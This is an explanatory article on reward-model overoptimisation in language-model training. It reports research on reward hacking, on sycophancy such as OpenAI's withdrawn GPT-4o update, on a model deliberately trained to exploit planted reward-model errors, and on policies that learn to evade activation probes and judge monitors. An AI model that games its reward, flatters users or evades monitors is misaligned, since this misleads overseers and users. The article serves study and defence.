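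The theorem doesn't cover ties between answers of different quality, because it assumes that each score corresponds to exactly one level of true reward. But the formula extends to these ties if q(u) becomes the average true reward of the base policy's answers with score u. At the top score, this average is low on the hard coding prompt, where ten in every eleven top-scoring answers are exploits, and high on the easy prompt.

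Zhang and colleagues also measured accuracy at the top for rubrics, lists of weighted yes/no criteria that a language model writes for each prompt. An answer's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. The first set of rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preferences on 66.2 percent of answer pairs from a weak model but only 40.3 percent of pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as wrong, and two good answers can easily meet the same criteria, so the second figure doesn't show that the rubrics were worse than guessing. Good answers may also be harder for any judge to rank.

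To break such ties, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 the two highest-scoring answers to a prompt and asked it to add criteria that distinguished them. For one medical prompt, it added a criterion for whether the answer recommended urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. After four rounds, accuracy on the pairs from the stronger model rose to 49.2 percent. On health questions, policies trained with the original rubrics won 21.7 percent of comparisons with a stronger model, while those trained with rubrics refined on four pairs won 31.4 percent. Drawing the pairs from a more varied set of models raised the win rate to 34.4 percent, and quality began to decline much later in training.

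Accuracy at the top doesn't perfectly predict the results of training, since the more varied pairs gave better policies but slightly lower accuracy (47.9 percent). GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics and judged the policies, which suited an experiment on overoptimisation but means the win rates could reflect its biases. Separate scores on a health benchmark, which rose from 0.30 to 0.35, make this less of a concern.

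### Exploits that training never rewarded

The exact solution treats every answer separately, so when two answers tie, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. But a real policy uses the same weights for all its answers, so rewarding one exploit can make others more common even when they bring no extra reward.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) produced this effect deliberately at Anthropic. They invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic articles, memos and chat logs that described these errors as real. After this training, the model could describe the errors but didn't exploit them more than before.

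Next, they trained it to exploit 47 of the errors, first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model. The simulated reward model gave no reward or penalty for exploiting the other five errors, so an answer that exploited one of them tied with an otherwise equal answer that didn't. They also removed from the first stage any examples in which one of the five could apply. The policy still began to exploit these five much more often. The results were similar with two other sets of five errors.

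The policy also picked up new errors from its prompt. When one of several news articles in the prompt reported that reward models favoured code blocks, the policy sometimes added a needless code block to its answer to a question about a different article. To check that the policy hadn't simply become more suggestible, Marks and colleagues compared this with its responses to articles about the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians. The policy followed the supposed preferences of reward models more often than those of other groups, whereas the difference had been close to zero before the training on exploits.

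Knowing about the errors mattered, because policies that went through the rest of the training without the synthetic documents showed much less of this behaviour. The experiment shows that a policy can learn to do what it has read that reward models favour, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, where nobody plants a list of errors. This result might help explain why training on code also made policies more sycophantic in the experiments of Beigi and colleagues, though those policies had no such list.

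In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and the same synthetic documents. Instead of reinforcement learning, they used direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The preferred answer in each pair exploited more of the 46 errors used in training. The researchers removed all data where the five held-out errors applied, yet the policy still came to exploit those errors more often. Policies that only imitated high-reward answers did not generalise to the held-out errors.

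The replication isn't fully independent, because it used the original documents and involved several of the original researchers, but it does show that the effect isn't limited to Claude or to reinforcement learning. Sheshadri and colleagues also found an internal feature that became active when the model exploited several unrelated reward-model errors, for example by recommending films or adding needless decimal places. The same feature was active when the model read the documents about these errors, which suggests that the model had linked its habits to what it had read. But the feature was also active on ordinary technical text, including chemistry, so its activity doesn't reliably indicate exploitation.

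## Can a better reward model tell them apart?

A better reward model can tell some exploits from genuine answers, mainly when they score equally because of gaps in the training comparisons. It can't when the equal scores accurately reflect the raters' choices, and correcting for one exploit can make another worse. Developers have tried combining several reward models, adding new comparisons and penalising single features such as length. They have also left the reward model unchanged and added a second signal, such as a penalty for answers that look unfamiliar.

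### Several reward models instead of one

To build an ensemble, developers train several reward models on the same comparisons and combine their scores, usually by taking the average or the lowest. They hope that if one model scores an exploit too highly, the others won't.

In the earlier example of correctness and length, any two weights that sum to 2 fit the training data. Suppose one member has weights of 1.5 on correctness and 0.5 on length, and another has the reverse. Both then score a correct answer of 200 tokens and a wrong answer of 300 tokens.

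| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Member that favours correctness | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Member that favours length | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Average | 3 | 3 |
| Lowest | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Averaging the members' scores leaves the two answers tied. Taking the lowest score favours the correct answer, because the members disagree more about the longer one. But this works only if the members share a scale, and each member's scores can be shifted by a different constant for each prompt. If one member's scores for a prompt are all 10 points below the other's, the lowest score is always that member's, so the ensemble adds nothing.

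The members also have to score the exploit differently from one another, and if the raters preferred it, every member that fits the data will score it above the genuine answer. Suppose members trained on the same data score an exploit 0.5 above the genuine answer on average, and each member's gap varies independently around that average with a standard deviation of 1. A single member then scores the exploit higher 69 percent of the time. Averaging 25 members reduces the standard deviation to 0.2, so the ensemble scores the exploit higher 99 percent of the time. If the average gap favoured the genuine answer by 0.5 instead, the same ensemble would be right 99 percent of the time.

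Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because their members make similar mistakes. Ensembles worked better when their members started from separately pretrained language models than when they differed only in fine-tuning, probably because the members' mistakes had less in common. In Beigi and colleagues' comparison, an ensemble was among the defences that left sycophancy well above its starting rate.

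### Retraining on exploits and on rearranged pairs

Developers can also look for exploits and add them to the training data. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a second policy to produce poor, unfamiliar answers that score highly. The reward model then trains on these answers. An exploit and a genuine answer with tied scores make an effective training pair, because a label on a tied pair changes the weights much more than a label that confirms a large gap.

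The search needs a way to recognise poor answers that the reward model overrates. If it relies on other reward models, it will miss exploits that fool all of them. More broadly, *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) argues that collecting representative good answers is fairly easy, but nobody can list every possible exploit. Retraining also produces a new reward model with errors of its own, so developers have to repeat the search.

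Another approach is to create pairs in which spurious features do not predict which answer is better. *RRM* (2024) does this without new raters by reusing answers to other prompts. An answer written for the prompt is labeled better than an answer written for a different one, and two answers written for other prompts are labeled a tie. In the example of correctness and length, a single tied pair of irrelevant answers that differ by 100 tokens would force the weight on length to 0, and the weight on correctness would then have to be 2.

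A neural network is more flexible than this two-weight model, so it could learn to ignore length in irrelevant answers and still reward it in relevant ones. Irrelevant answers also provide little evidence about flattery, because a flattering answer is normally on topic.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) instead adds a penalty during training. Developers name a spurious variable, such as length, and the penalty discourages the reward model from depending on it. The aim is for the score to stay the same when only that variable changes. Developers must know that the variable is spurious, and Lamparth and colleagues point out that identifying causes requires assumptions that preference data can't supply.

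### What a length penalty did to a policy

Lamparth and colleagues tested what happens to a policy when developers remove one bias from the reward. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 against an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork family, with a penalty for length:

$$\tilde{r}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}(y)}{100}$$

With λ at 8, an answer needs 8 more points from the reward model to make up for 100 extra tokens. The researchers trained four policies at each of three values of λ, for 600 steps each. They then gave the policies multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark and trivia questions from TriviaQA. For the trivia questions, the policies had to write their own answers and state the probability that each answer was right.

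| Measure | Base policy | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of confidence as a sign of correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers dropped when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

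The penalty shortened answers as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy held steady. But with the strongest penalty, the policies got more trivia questions wrong, stated higher confidence and became worse at signalling which answers were right. Training without the penalty left all three measures near the base policy's level, so the penalty caused these changes.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution: optimisation pressure moves from the penalised feature to a related one. Hedging is a plausible link between the two features here. A phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" adds about ten tokens, which lowers the score by about 0.8 points at λ = 8, and reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower.

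This explanation covers only a small part of the result. Stated confidence exceeded trivia accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points with the strongest penalty. Of that 19-point increase, 15 points came from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence. Dropping hedges could account for the 4 points, but it doesn't explain why the policies got more questions wrong, so the evidence that the penalty was harmful is stronger than the evidence for how it caused harm.

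The size of the harm is also uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for trivia accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29 to 52 percent, and the small drop at λ = 4 is within the margin of error. All twelve runs used the same base policy and reward model.

Sycophancy didn't change significantly, but another measurement in the paper suggests it could in some settings. The researchers analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty on such prompts would favour sycophantic answers.

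### Four outcomes with identical audits

Lamparth and colleagues classify a repair by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They call the repair a success if the true reward rises and no other spurious feature changes, and a contaminated success if the true reward rises but another spurious feature also changes. They call it bias substitution if another spurious feature changes and the true reward stays the same or falls, and overcorrection if the true reward falls although no other spurious feature changes.

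Developers usually evaluate a repair on an audit distribution, a fixed set of answers. According to Theorem 3.9, no score calculated on such a set can reliably separate these four outcomes, even if the auditors know the true reward of every answer. For any β, there are four base policies that are consistent with the same audit results but each lead to a different outcome.

The proof uses a construction that is easy to follow with three features. Suppose each answer has a length l, a confidence c and an accuracy a, measured in standard deviations from the base policy's average. The true reward is accuracy. The reward model adds up all three features, and the repair subtracts length:

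$$R = a, \qquad r = l + c + a, \qquad r' = c + a$$

The three features vary independently in the audit set. The repair looks perfect there because the corrected score no longer depends on length and still depends on the other two features exactly as before.

If the base policy's features follow a normal distribution, training moves the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Let β be 1, and let confidence and accuracy be uncorrelated in the base policy's answers. Training on the original reward then raises accuracy and confidence each by 1 plus its correlation with length, while training on the corrected reward raises each by 1. The next table shows the four base policies, with the sign of one correlation changed from the paper's version so that confidence rises, as it did in the experiment.

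| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Confidence, original → corrected reward | Accuracy, original → corrected reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 → 1 | 1.25 → 1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 → 1 | 1.5 → 1 | Overcorrection |

The audit results are the same in every row because each row uses the same audit set, reward model and repair. The policies trained on the corrected reward also have the same average confidence and accuracy across rows. The rows differ in what the original reward would have produced, which depends on how length correlates with the other features in the base policy's answers. In the last row, longer answers tend to be more accurate, so rewarding length happened to raise accuracy, and the repair removes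 that benefit.

Adding more features or test answers to the audit wouldn't solve the problem. The theorem already assumes the auditors know the complete joint distribution of scores, true rewards and features in the audit set, but they lack information about the answers that training will produce.

Ranking tests also miss changes in the scale of the scores. If a repair halves all the scores, every answer keeps its rank, so the share of correctly ranked pairs stays the same. But the policy trains as if β had doubled and stays closer to the base policy. A developer could mistake this weaker optimisation for a successful correction. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the spread of the scores before and after a repair.

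The theorem shows that misleading audits are possible, but it doesn't show that they are common. It also relies on audit answers that differ from the base policy's. If developers sample the audit answers from the base policy and know β, they can weight each answer by e^{r/β} to estimate the averages of both trained policies without training them. These estimates become unreliable under strong optimisation, when the trained policy mostly gives answers that the base policy rarely produces.

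The classification is also strict in that it counts any change in another spurious feature as contamination, even an improvement. If length and confidence were positively correlated in the base policy's answers, the repair would make the policy less overconfident, but the result would still count as only a contaminated success, even if true reward rose.

### Comparing the trained policies

Under Theorem 3.10, developers can tell the outcomes apart if they know the average true reward and the average of each spurious feature, measured on answers from both trained policies. The proof is short because Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by these same quantities. The difficult parts are measuring the true reward and deciding which features count as spurious, and the theorem doesn't help with either.

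The researchers advise developers to run best-of-N or a short training run with and without the repair, and to measure correctness along with at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Developers should repeat the comparison with at least two unrelated base policies, though even then the result covers only the features they measured.

If the true reward falls, a developer can apply the repair at partial strength. In some cases a weaker repair improves the true reward, which means the full repair was too strong. In the overcorrection row above, applying a fraction k of the repair lowers accuracy by 0.5k, so the repair does harm at any strength.

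Lamparth and colleagues applied their standard to 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning, and none reported enough to certify a success. Five showed a lower true reward in at least one setting. Another 12 measured an improvement in the answers of trained or selected policies but didn't report the effect on a stated set of other spurious features. The remaining 13 had no such measure of true reward. None of the 30 measured confidence in the answers that optimisation produced.

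Many of the repairs may have worked despite the missing evidence, and a rise in true reward is valuable even if another feature shifts. But the survey undermines claims to have removed a bias without side effects, including claims about a method that three of the survey's researchers had helped develop earlier. That method removes a direction from the activations, and in their new tests it still improved the true reward for four of five reward models.

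They also retested a correction by Huang and colleagues (2025), which fits a smooth curve to score against length and subtracts it. Across all answers to AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the correction cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models tended to give higher scores to shorter answers after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On school maths problems, all five models tended to give higher scores to longer answers after the correction.

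As with ODIN, the low correlation across prompts hid a preference within prompts, which is what affects selection and training. The correction worsened AlpacaEval results for two of the reward models and improved them for two others. For one model, accuracy on maths problems fell by 3.6 points.

The choice of audit set can change the correction. Lamparth and colleagues cite Findeis and colleagues (2025), who tested a rule that prefers neutral answers to informative ones. The rule matched 58.0 percent of the relevant human choices in the PRISM dataset but 40.8 percent of those in Chatbot Arena. A developer who estimated this preference from one dataset would correct it in the wrong direction for the other.

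### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and lower the scores of answers that look unfamiliar to it. Their method, which they call caution, is for best-of-N. They train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers from the base policy. The predictor should be accurate on similar answers and inaccurate on unusual ones. Its squared error is then subtracted from the score:

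$$r_{\text{caution}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\left\| P(x,y) - h(x,y) \right\|^2$$

Here h is the reward model's activations at one layer, P is the prediction and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If an exploit and a genuine answer both score 0.9 but have prediction errors of 2 and 0.5, a λ of 0.2 lowers their scores to 0.5 and 0.8. This separates them, which a KL penalty can't do.

The researchers sampled up to 512 answers per problem from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and trained the predictor only on answers to school maths problems from GSM8K. They tested it on GSM8K, harder maths problems from MATH-500 and varied reasoning tasks from BigBench-Hard. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

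| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

Caution prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On BigBench-Hard, choosing answers by the reward model's score alone reduced accuracy to almost zero. Choosing them by familiarity alone avoided this, even though the predictor had been trained only on maths.

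Familiarity alone also beat the combination on both unfamiliar benchmarks, so adding the reward model's scores made results worse there. On GSM8K, adding them raised accuracy by about a point. Much of the gain therefore came from avoiding odd answers rather than judging quality better. It also mattered which network's activations the predictor learned to imitate. When Yu and colleagues used a random network instead of the reward model, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was at most 74.9 percent, compared with 81.0 percent for caution at its best setting.

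In a simplified setting with a linear true reward, caution provably improves on ordinary best-of-N, and its advantage grows at least in proportion to the square root of log N. The proof needs strong assumptions, including some about the reward model's errors.

Caution penalises exploits that the base policy rarely produces, but it gives common ones little or no penalty because they are familiar. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, base policies already gave sycophantic answers about a third of the time. A predictor trained on such answers would treat flattery as normal. The tests of Caution used the penalty only to select among answers to problems with checkable solutions, so they don't show how well it would work if a policy trained against it.

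### A direction for answers that look like cheating

A language model's internal representations as it reads an answer could also provide a second signal. The classifier of Beigi and colleagues transferred poorly between conversation and code, but *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) offers preliminary evidence that a different method can recognise unfamiliar ways of cheating.

The researchers used 100 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer gamed the stated measure of success and the other did the task. The pairs covered 33 ways of gaming the measure, including keyword stuffing, fabricated citations and requests to the judge for a high mark. The researchers ran the answers through three open-weight language models. They then took the difference between a model's activations at the end of the gamed answer and at the end of the genuine one, and averaged it across 70 of the pairs.

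They then translated this difference into words, using a matrix that estimates how activations in a middle layer affect the words a model produces. For Gemma 4 the strongest words included "ironically" and "bizarre", and for Magistral they included "joke" and "fake". The researchers built a new direction from the top fifteen words, subtracted a direction for common English words, and scored each answer by how far its activations pointed in the resulting direction.

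| Model | AUC, new pairs | AUC, unseen cheating methods | AUC, length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.919 | 0.928 | 0.593 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.926 | 0.969 | 0.607 |
| Magistral | 0.902 | 0.914 | 0.593 |

For the third column, the researchers removed every pair that used one method, rebuilt the direction and tested it on the removed pairs. The direction generalised well, and length explains little of the result. But all the methods came from one dataset. The researchers also didn't select pairs with similar reward scores, so the test doesn't show how well the direction separates tied answers.

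The direction also seems to detect absurdity more than cheating. It worked best on answers that read strangely, such as strings of jargon, and worst on plausible fabricated citations and excessive politeness. Braun and colleagues conclude that it doesn't reveal an intention to cheat. The flattering answer about church windows reads like ordinary text, so the direction would probably miss it. If developers subtracted this signal from the reward, a policy could learn to exploit the reward model in less obvious ways, though nobody appears to have tested this.

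### What a high benchmark rank shows

RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench both test reward models on fixed sets of answers, but they measure more than how many pairs a model ranks correctly. RewardBench 2 includes questions with several correct answers. A good reward model should score these about equally and above the wrong ones, so the benchmark distinguishes a deserved tie between correct answers from a harmful tie between a correct answer and a wrong one. RM-Bench includes pairs in which the worse answer has the more appealing length or formatting. A model that relies on those features does badly on such pairs.

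A high rank is therefore evidence that a reward model makes fewer mistakes on answers like those in the benchmark. It is weaker evidence of how well the model will score the answers that a policy finds through optimisation. The reward model in the length-penalty experiment belongs to the family that led RewardBench 2 when Fein and colleagues tested it. Models from that family still scored confident wrong maths answers above hedged correct ones.

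Lamparth and colleagues review several attempts to check how well benchmark results predict the outcome of training. Wen and colleagues (2025), in a different study from the one on misled evaluators, trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. They then optimised policies against each model, using the others in turn as the true reward. The rank correlation between accuracy on the original RewardBench and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Benchmark accuracy clearly helps predict policy quality, but reward models with similar accuracy still produced quite different policies.

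Ivison and colleagues (2024) compared four reward models by using each to train the same 13-billion-parameter policy. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the weakest policy on average, and one that scored 73.6 produced the strongest. This is only weak evidence that reward models with higher scores produce worse policies, because the policies' averages differed by only 1.2 points, each result came from a single run, and policies were trained with a smaller KL penalty when the reward model was larger.

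Policies trained with reward models of similar accuracy can also differ noticeably. Shen and colleagues (2023) retrained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on pairs of contrasting instructions. Its accuracy on preference tests changed by at most one point, but human raters found the policy trained with it useful 57.8 percent of the time, compared with 50.9 percent for the policy trained with the original.

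RewardBench 2 found that a reward model's high benchmark score may not carry over to PPO when the reward model and the policy come from different model families. A ranking that gives each reward model a single score can't show this dependence on the policy. Kim and colleagues predicted overoptimisation more successfully with a test that compared one correct maths solution with nine wrong ones, so a fixed test can work well when it resembles the selection it is meant to predict.

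### Do rubrics solve the problem?

Rubrics list their criteria, so developers can see which qualities earn points. They still give some answers equal scores, and Zhang and colleagues broke some of these ties by adding criteria. But a rubric can only reward what someone has written into it, and a policy can satisfy the wording of a criterion without serving its purpose. For instance, an answer might cite a source for every claim even though the sources don't support the claims.

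Judging the trained policy with the same rubric can hide this failure. Lamparth and colleagues cite Mahmoud and colleagues' (2026) finding that a judge using the same specification as the reward follows the proxy. They recommend evaluating with an independent specification. Their theorem on audits also applies to rubric scores, since a rubric still produces a single number that a policy can optimise.

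Written criteria don't guarantee agreement about quality either. In Jafari Meimandi and colleagues' (2026) study of mental health advice, three psychiatrists rated the same answers with a shared rubric. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Using interviews, the researchers traced the consistent differences between the psychiatrists to incompatible clinical approaches rather than careless rating. Averaging scores from more psychiatrists would give a steadier number but wouldn't settle which approach the reward should follow.

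## Can a reward model be the only check on optimisation?

A reward model can be the only check while optimisation is light, but developers need some other measurement to know how light it has to be. Under strong optimisation the score isn't enough, because high-scoring answers become more common, and among them exploits and genuine answers can have nearly the same score. Telling them apart therefore requires information that the score lacks.

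Bayes' rule makes the last step exact. For answers with the score s,

$$\frac{P(\text{exploit}\mid s)}{P(\text{genuine}\mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{exploit})}{P(\text{genuine})}\cdot\frac{p(s\mid \text{exploit})}{p(s\mid \text{genuine})}$$

If exploits and genuine answers are equally likely to get that score, the last factor is 1, and knowing the score doesn't change the odds. On the hard coding prompt, exploits therefore stay ten times as common as genuine solutions among the top-scoring answers. A chart of the average reward can't show this, because it uses only the scores.

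The missing information can still come from the same network. Beigi and colleagues' classifier found some of it in the reward model's activations, and Sharma and colleagues recovered some by prompting the reward model to judge factual accuracy. The last factor isn't always 1, either. The public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested scored corrections above flattery on most prompts, so their scores contained some evidence about which answers were genuine.

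### The case for relying on the score

Many tasks have no better training signal than a reward model's score. No program can check advice about a difficult conversation, and people can't read every answer that a policy produces in training. Training on these scores also improves models. In Beigi and colleagues' runs, plain PPO made Llama 2 much more helpful, though sycophancy also doubled.

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report that training on realistic scenarios aimed at beneficial traits improved results on dozens of benchmarks. The gains extended beyond the areas used in training and persisted under adversarial pressure. OpenAI was studying its own methods, but the results are evidence against the view that optimising for qualities such as honesty always leads to exploits.

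Light optimisation also comes with a guarantee that holds however bad the reward model is. Best-of-N can select an exploit only if at least one of the N answers is an exploit. If the base policy produces exploits at a rate p, then

$$P(\text{exploit selected}) \le 1-(1-p)^N \le Np$$

An exploit that appears once in 10,000 answers can't make up more than 0.16 percent of selections when the reward model picks the best of 16 answers. With 1,000 answers to pick from, the limit is about 10 percent. A limit on KL divergence protects less, since a KL divergence of 1 lets the same exploit reach almost 16 percent of answers.

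The guarantee helps little with exploits that are already common. If a third of the base policy's answers are sycophantic, four samples will include at least one 80 percent of the time. A small N therefore protects well against strange text that happens to score highly, but poorly against flattery.

### Finding the safe range

Developers can find how much optimisation is safe by plotting a separate measure of quality against the number of training steps, the KL divergence, or N in best-of-N sampling. The safe range ends where this measure stops rising. They have to measure the policy's own answers, because a fixed audit set can't show how a repair or a new reward will affect training.

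The limit also depends on the task. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, stopping every run at step 3,000 would have been early enough for verbosity and sycophancy but about 2,000 steps too late for code. Developers need to measure the limit again when they change the reward model, policy or set of prompts.

The usual sign that a run has left the safe range is a score that keeps rising while the separate measure stalls or falls. But one measure may not be enough, since hidden tests alone would not have revealed the gaming in Beigi and colleagues' code runs. Developers also need to count exploits directly, including outside the trained task, because exploits can spread from one task to another.

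These measurements take many answers. A developer needs about 350 answers from before the change and 350 from after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the share of good answers from 70 to 60 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a fall from 70 to 65 percent takes about 1,400 of each. If 1 percent of answers are exploits, someone must read about 300 answers to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, or about 600 if they recognise only half of the exploits they read.

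Early stopping and a small N therefore still rely on a second source of information, but to set the limit on optimisation rather than to judge each answer.

### Two checks that miss the same exploits

Suppose each of two checks misses 10 percent of exploits. If their errors are independent, only 1 percent of exploits pass both. If they miss the same ones, 10 percent still pass, and the second check adds nothing. In between, with ρ as the correlation between their misses, the share that passes is

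$$0.1^2 + \rho \cdot 0.1 \cdot 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09\rho$$

The next table applies this to 1,000 high-scoring answers, of which 900 are exploits and 100 are genuine. It assumes that neither check rejects any genuine answers.

| Correlation between misses | Exploits that pass both checks | Exploits left | Exploits' share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | about 50 | 33% |
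| 1 | 10% | 90 | 47% |

Two checks' misses can be correlated even if different people built the checks from different data, because some exploits are harder to detect than others. Suppose a fifth of exploits are subtle, and each check misses half of those at random but catches the rest. Each check then misses 10 percent of all exploits, and 5 percent get past both. Optimisation could make this worse by removing the exploits that are easy to catch. If only subtle ones remained, each check would miss half of them and a quarter would get past both.

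Developers also lose some genuine answers when they add a second check. If each check wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine answers and developers reject any answer that either one flags, they lose up to 10 percent of genuine answers.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT because the new version was too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had several reward signals and stages of review, but most of the evidence it relied on came from what users liked.

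According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed the use of memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In a post earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

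A new signal can have this effect even if the original reward model is as good as before. With invented numbers, suppose the primary signal scores a correction 1 point above a flattering answer, while the signal from users scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the primary signal has 80 percent of the weight, the correction leads by 0.4. If it has two thirds of the weight, the answers tie, and if it has 60 percent, the flattering answer leads by 0.2.

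Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations and an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Both looked good, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, and none of the release evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

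The newsletter Interconnects estimates that OpenAI's process gives it on the order of hundreds of signals to check before a release, so the problem wasn't a shortage of checks. But A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage, which largely repeat the information in the new reward signal. A model that had learned to please users would therefore be expected to do well on them. The expert testers supplied different information but had no number for it.

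OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see from early use that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would let behavioural problems block a launch even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process, promised to weigh hands-on testing more heavily, and planned an optional early testing phase for users. It also said it would change how it collected feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted for more.

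OpenAI published no measurements of how much each change contributed to the problem, and it called its assessment early. The evidence that its tests missed the problem is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the thumbs-up signal caused it.

### What happens when the second check joins the reward

A developer with a good detector will be tempted to train against it by subtracting a penalty from the reward. An exploit that the detector misses can still score as highly as a genuine answer. The penalty may remove many exploits, but the developer can no longer use the detector as independent evidence that the penalty worked.

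How quickly this happens depends partly on how often the detector influences training. Using the detector once, to choose among 16 finished versions of a policy, conveys at most 4 bits of information about the detector. Using it to set a penalty for each of 256 answers at each of 400 training steps gives the policy feedback from more than 100,000 verdicts.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, ran training of this size with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They built three tasks, each with one loophole. The loopholes let the policy earn reward by interfering with code tests, agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, or inventing details in a biography. They used two kinds of monitor, a probe on the policy's activations and a larger language model that judges the text, and repeated each experiment ten times.

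When Wong and colleagues simply penalised answers that a monitor flagged on coding tasks, most runs still ended in reward hacking. A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would work. They also simulated monitors with 90 or 70 percent accuracy by randomly flipping some of the true labels. These matched or outperformed real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. A real monitor tends to miss the same kinds of answer each time, which gives the policy a pattern to learn that random errors don't.

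The real judges also shared weaknesses. In three of the runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43 percent. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in training, fell by 30 to 34 percent on the same policies. The confidence intervals are wide, but using a different company's model clearly doesn't guarantee an independent check. More capable judges did lose less accuracy when Wong and colleagues used them in training.

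Larger penalties suppressed more hacking but were more likely to teach the policy to evade the monitor, and at the harshest setting 40 percent of runs collapsed into wrong answers. Discarding flagged answers instead of penalising them gives the policy less to learn from. This brought no benefit with judges, but with probes it prevented the policy from shifting its activations to avoid detection. Some runs still found exploits that the probe had never detected.

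Using easier problems also reduced reward hacking. Without any monitor, all runs on the hard coding problems ended in reward hacking, compared with 60 percent on an easier set. This is expected, because a policy has less to gain from an exploit when it can often solve the problem honestly.

The researchers then combined the changes that had worked. In the medical task, both kinds of monitor reduced sycophancy to the level seen in training without the loophole, with little or no loss of performance. In the biography task, an improved judge fully suppressed the hacking, while the probe reduced it by only 9 points. That probe had caught 68 percent of the bad answers in its own training data, but only about 30 percent of those that appeared as the policy trained. Wong and colleagues stress that no method fully removed reward hacking without some effect on performance, and they tested only one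 small model.

*Steering RL Training*, an earlier benchmark with the same coding loophole, had a better result: a probe-based penalty eliminated the gaming in all three runs, although the probe was only 80 percent accurate during training. The researchers had trained that probe on examples of the loophole, which probably explains much of the difference. Wong and colleagues also found that probes trained on the loophole suppressed gaming, though in new runs the policy still learned to shift its activations. Developers rarely have examples of an exploit before it appears.

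### What each check adds and what it costs

| Check | Information it adds | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Results on inputs that the reward didn't cover | Writing the tests and keeping them out of training | Failures that nobody wrote a test for |
| Human spot checks | A reader's judgement, including of faults nobody has named | Minutes of work per answer | Rare exploits and persuasive errors |
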